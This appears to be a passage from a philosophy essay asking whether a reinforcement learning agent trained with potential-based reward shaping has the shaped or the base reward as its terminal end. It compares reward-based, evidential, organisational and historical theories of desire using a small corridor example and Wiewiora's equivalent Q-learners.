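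This approach, which *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) calls the goal-based view, faces a regress problem. People acquire new terminal goals, and learning seems the natural explanation. But learning needs a target that determines what counts as an improvement, and terminal goals were supposed to provide that target. If an earlier goal guided the learning, we can ask where that goal came from.

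For a trained network, the regress has an obvious stopping place in the reward. Haas (2022) notes in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind* that machine learning researchers design the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve. We could therefore explain how an agent came to pursue high potential, in the short fork for example, by saying that R' rewarded it. But high potential then looks like a means to R'. If we insist that it became an end in its own right, we must explain when something that training rewarded stops being a means, and the regress argument suggests that the goal-based view has trouble doing so.

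### Reward received and reward expected

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder define wanting in terms of reward, in a theory that Schroeder proposed in 2004 and the two developed in 2014. As Pober explains it, to want something for its own sake is for your reward system to treat it as a reward, where "reward" means whatever triggers reinforcement learning. The theory identifies desires with states of the part of the system that registers reward as it arrives, not with states of the part that predicts it.

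A shaped agent receives R'. Reaching the goal from s3 brings 0.4 and entering y brings 0.45, with no part of either number marked as a hint. The theory therefore seems to make the shaped total the agent's terminal end. It also seems to make the critic irrelevant, because V and Φ are predictions. Arpaly and Schroeder rejected the idea that predictions of reward could be desires, since predictions are true or false and desires are neither. On this theory, even if we showed conclusively that the critic stores V and Φ separately, we would learn nothing about what the agent wants.

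The evidence would have to come from whatever produces the reward. In an animal that is part of the brain, but in machine learning it is usually code outside the network. Schroeder holds that to have a lasting desire for something is to be organised so that representing it helps produce reward signals. If we count the training code as part of the agent, the code contains two such contributors, one that checks for the goal and one that calculates the change in potential. The agent would then want gains in potential as well as the goal. If we don't count the code, the agent has no reward system, so it wants nothing, even while it walks down the corridor.

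It is also not entirely clear what treating something as a reward involves. In one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, Juan is learning to dance, and his partner smiles when he gets a step right. The smile is a reward if his brain responds with a positive learning signal. But a fully expected reward produces no such signal. Pober describes an experiment in which monkeys learned to press a lever for juice when a light blinked. Their dopamine neurons responded at first to the juice and later to the light, even though the juice was still a reward.

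The two criteria give different results for the shaped agent. Suppose an agent that normally goes to x strays into y. It receives 0.45 from shaping, so shaping counts as a reward if receiving it is enough. Its learning signal is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.18. Without shaping, the signal would be the same, 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.18. If learning signals determined ends, a fully trained shaped agent would therefore have the same ends as an unshaped one.

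A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more basic objection, that Schroeder's 2004 book conflates two senses of "reward" and so makes a theory of reinforcement appear to reveal the nature of desire. In ordinary speech a reward is something you want, often something you have worked for, while in psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour. The objection is especially strong for a trained network, because the reward in its training code is a reward only in the technical sense. We cannot infer that the agent wants R' just because engineers call it a reward.

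The same review criticizes Schroeder's theory for turning a hungry child's desire for a roll into a mere means to a balanced body chemistry. It seems just as forced to say that an agent wants to reach the goal only as a means to a higher total shaped reward.

In his revised theory, Pober links desire to the reward system's predictions instead of to the reward received. His main argument is that desires move us to act, and received reward can't do that because it comes after the act, while expected reward comes before. He gives the example of Homer, who buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. He did not want the bar according to the original theory, since it brought no reward, but he did according to the revised theory, because his reward system predicted one.

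The revised theory makes the critic relevant again. The critic outputs V', the reward that the agent expects, but this cannot fully explain the agent's preferences because it is highest in the cell furthest from the goal. What the agent expects from a move also includes the immediate reward. With that included, the totals are 0.6 for stepping forward from s2 and 0.429 for stepping back, which match the agent's preferences.

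A total also doesn't show which events the agent is predicting, and we would need to know that to learn what a shaped agent wants. Pober distinguishes the thing a person wants from the cues that predict it, as the light predicted the juice. Separate storage would be useful evidence. If V responded to signs that the goal was near, and Φ to signs that the potential was about to fall, we might conclude that the agent wanted the goal and was averse to the fall.

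But we should also ask what the agent does with each prediction. In answer to Arpaly and Schroeder's objection, Pober points out that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny tomorrow. The two states differ in their roles. If the day turns out grey, you should give up the belief. The desire would give you a reason to use a machine that controlled the weather, if you had one.

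By this standard, the Φ in our critic looks like a belief about how much shaping reward the agent will lose. Training corrects it when the shaping rewards turn out differently, and in the ordinary task it never favours one action over another. Training can also correct V, but in a planner V guides choices as well.

The original and revised theories differ on whether a planner wants what it pursues when its values leave out the repayment. In the earlier fork, a planner that combined R' with V went to y because it expected 1.17 from the move, when the true shaped total was 0.72. Arpaly and Schroeder discuss a parallel case in addiction. On their reading of the neuroscience, the addict's reward system predicts more reward than the drug delivers. They say the excess drives the addict's behaviour without being part of what the addict wants, and they would presumably say the same of the planner.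 On the revised theory, the excess expectation is part of the desire, so the planner does want to go to y.

Haas defends a third theory, the valuational theory, which counts both reward and expected value as desire. It uses expected value to explain wanting something as a means. For example, grinding coffee beans has a high expected value because it leads to a cup of coffee, but it is not rewarding in itself. A critic estimates expected values, so on this theory anything we find in it concerns what the agent wants as a means. To find what the agent wants as an end, we would have to examine a learned model of the reward.

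### Reward as evidence

All these theories assume that some reward in the system, received or expected, is what the agent wants. A forum commenter writing as paul dfr calls the usual assumption the constitutive reading of reward and contrasts it with an evidential one, on which a reward signal only provides information about what is valuable. De Font-Reaulx defends the evidential reading by comparing reward to sight. Light on the retina provides information about how far away an object is, but the distance is a fact about the object, not the light. In his view, a reward signal likewise provides information about a hidden quantity, basic value, which is what the mind is trying to obtain.

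On this reading, a shaped reward could be misleading evidence about the base reward. De Font-Reaulx notes that the ordinary learning rule finds the right values if the signal is correct on average at each step. If the basic value is R, then R' is wrong at each step by the shaping term, and a critic that learns from R' as if it were R ends up wrong by Φ(s) in every state. This error is unusually harmless because it never changes which action looks best.

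A critic that stored V and Φ separately might use V as its estimate of what matters and Φ as a correction that explains why the signal differs, much as people who know how an optical illusion works can discount what they seem to see. This is probably the best argument that separate storage reveals R as the agent's terminal end.

Yet a critic whose target was R' might compute V' from the same two parts because that was easiest. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as the quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, so we would have to find out which quantity does that. V and V' drive choices equally well within the task. Letting the agent choose its starting cell could distinguish them, since V favours s3 and V' favours s1.

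### Does it matter how the agent is organised?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that behaviour alone shows whether something is intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but all the intelligence in its answers would belong to the people who wrote the stored conversations.

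Block's argument was about intelligence, and extending it to ends is a further step, though a fairly natural one. A planner might step forward in the corridor because it predicts a reward at the goal. A list with "forward" written next to each cell would produce the same behavior, but only the planner contains anything we could call an aim. Goldstein and Levinstein take a similar approach to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examining internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

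On such a view, separate storage would matter a good deal, but the role of Φ would matter more than its presence. If Φ were an additional end, we would expect a planner to keep searching for routes to high potential even after it knew the way to the goal. We would expect a hint to direct the search early on and lose its influence as the agent learned more. In the critic we have imagined, Φ makes a prediction accurate and then cancels when the agent compares actions, so it is neither an additional end nor a hint.

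So on an organisational view, the answer to the first question is probably no, at least for this critic. The second question is harder. A planner that adds up predictions of R' seems to have R' as its end. But we could also draw the boundary so that one component holds the agent's goal and another holds its beliefs about the reward it will receive.

A defender of the view can reply that some boundaries explain more than others. Suppose damage to one component made the agent bad at finding the goal, while damage to the other left it just as good at finding the goal but wrong about how much reward it would get. That would be a reason to call the first component a want and the second a belief. But this reason depends on our assumption that the agent's purpose is to find the goal, because both damaged versions would be wrong if judged as predictors of the shaped total.

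### Function, history and what the designer meant

Other philosophers hold that what a system wants depends on its history. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Fred Dretske's account, in which an internal state gets its content through learning. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets has a visual state that correlates with red pellets, and learning connected that state to pecking because of the correlation. But AlexNet, a network that labels images, also meets Dretske's conditions, though it pursues no goals. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to how present outputs affect later inputs and rewards. On this account, a system has goals if it came to produce its outputs because they contributed to greater reward over an episode.

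On this account, a reinforcement learner keeps its goals after training stops, while a network trained on labelled examples to copy the learner's every move has no goals. Inspecting the weights could therefore provide only clues. The training record would be the decisive evidence, and the reward in that record is R'.

But the same record supports R equally well. Stepping forward from s2 is worth 0.171 more than stepping back under either reward, so this choice contributed as much to the base total as to the shaped total. Philosophers of biology often separate such cases by asking which effect made the difference. For example, a heart thumps whenever it pumps, but only the pumping keeps the animal alive. That test favors R, because the total shaping reward from a given state is the same whatever the agent does.

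The test gives a different result for anything the agent learned before its critic had adjusted to the shaping. During that period, gains in potential affected what the agent learned, so a habit that survives from then might have the function of raising Φ. But something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. An early habit may likewise have survived only because nothing in later training removed it.

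The designer's intentions don settle the agent's terminal end, even if the designer wanted R and added the shaping only to speed up learning. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted their bicycle agent to reach a goal, but it would be odd to say that the agent shared this end while it rode in circles. Butlin's discussion of the copying network also counts against the appeal to intentions. He calls it a mere gloss to say that the copy acts for the sake of later rewards, because its learning process was not sensitive to them. Similarly, the shaped agent's learning process never received R and the shaping term separately.

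Anyone who still thinks the designer's intention determines the agent's terminal end has to accept that two identical networks could have different ends. This is not absurd if ends depend on history. Butlin accepts a similar consequence, that an exact replica of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. But if history determines the agent's end, finding V and Φ stored separately cannot settle what that end is.

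### Two learners that behave alike

Wiewiora compares two Q-learners. One starts at Q₀ and is trained with shaping rewards from the potential Φ, while the other starts at Q₀ + Φ and is trained without shaping. Given the same experiences, they make the same choices, but the shaped learner's table ends at Q* − Φ and the other's ends at Q*. The theories differ on whether the two learners have the same terminal end.

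| View | Do they have the same end? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based or interpretationist | Yes, unless the choice of a starting cell counts | They choose alike within the task |
| Original reward theory | No | One receives R' and the other receives R |
| Revised reward theory | Probably not | They expect different rewards |
| Organisational | Probably yes | Both compare entries in one table, and a constant added to a state's entries plays no part |
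| Historical | Unclear | Different rewards trained them, but the differences between actions were the same |

Neither learner stores V and Φ separately after training. Any theory on which the two learners have different ends must therefore base that difference on something else, and separate storage is not necessary for two agents to want different things.

If Q₀ is zero, the revised reward theory oddly implies that the learner that wants high potential early in training is the one that never receives a shaping reward. The shaped learner begins with no expectations. The other begins by expecting 0.3 from s2, although it has received nothing there and will never be rewarded for potential. It resembles Homer unwrapping his chocolate bar. It stops wanting high potential as experience corrects its table.
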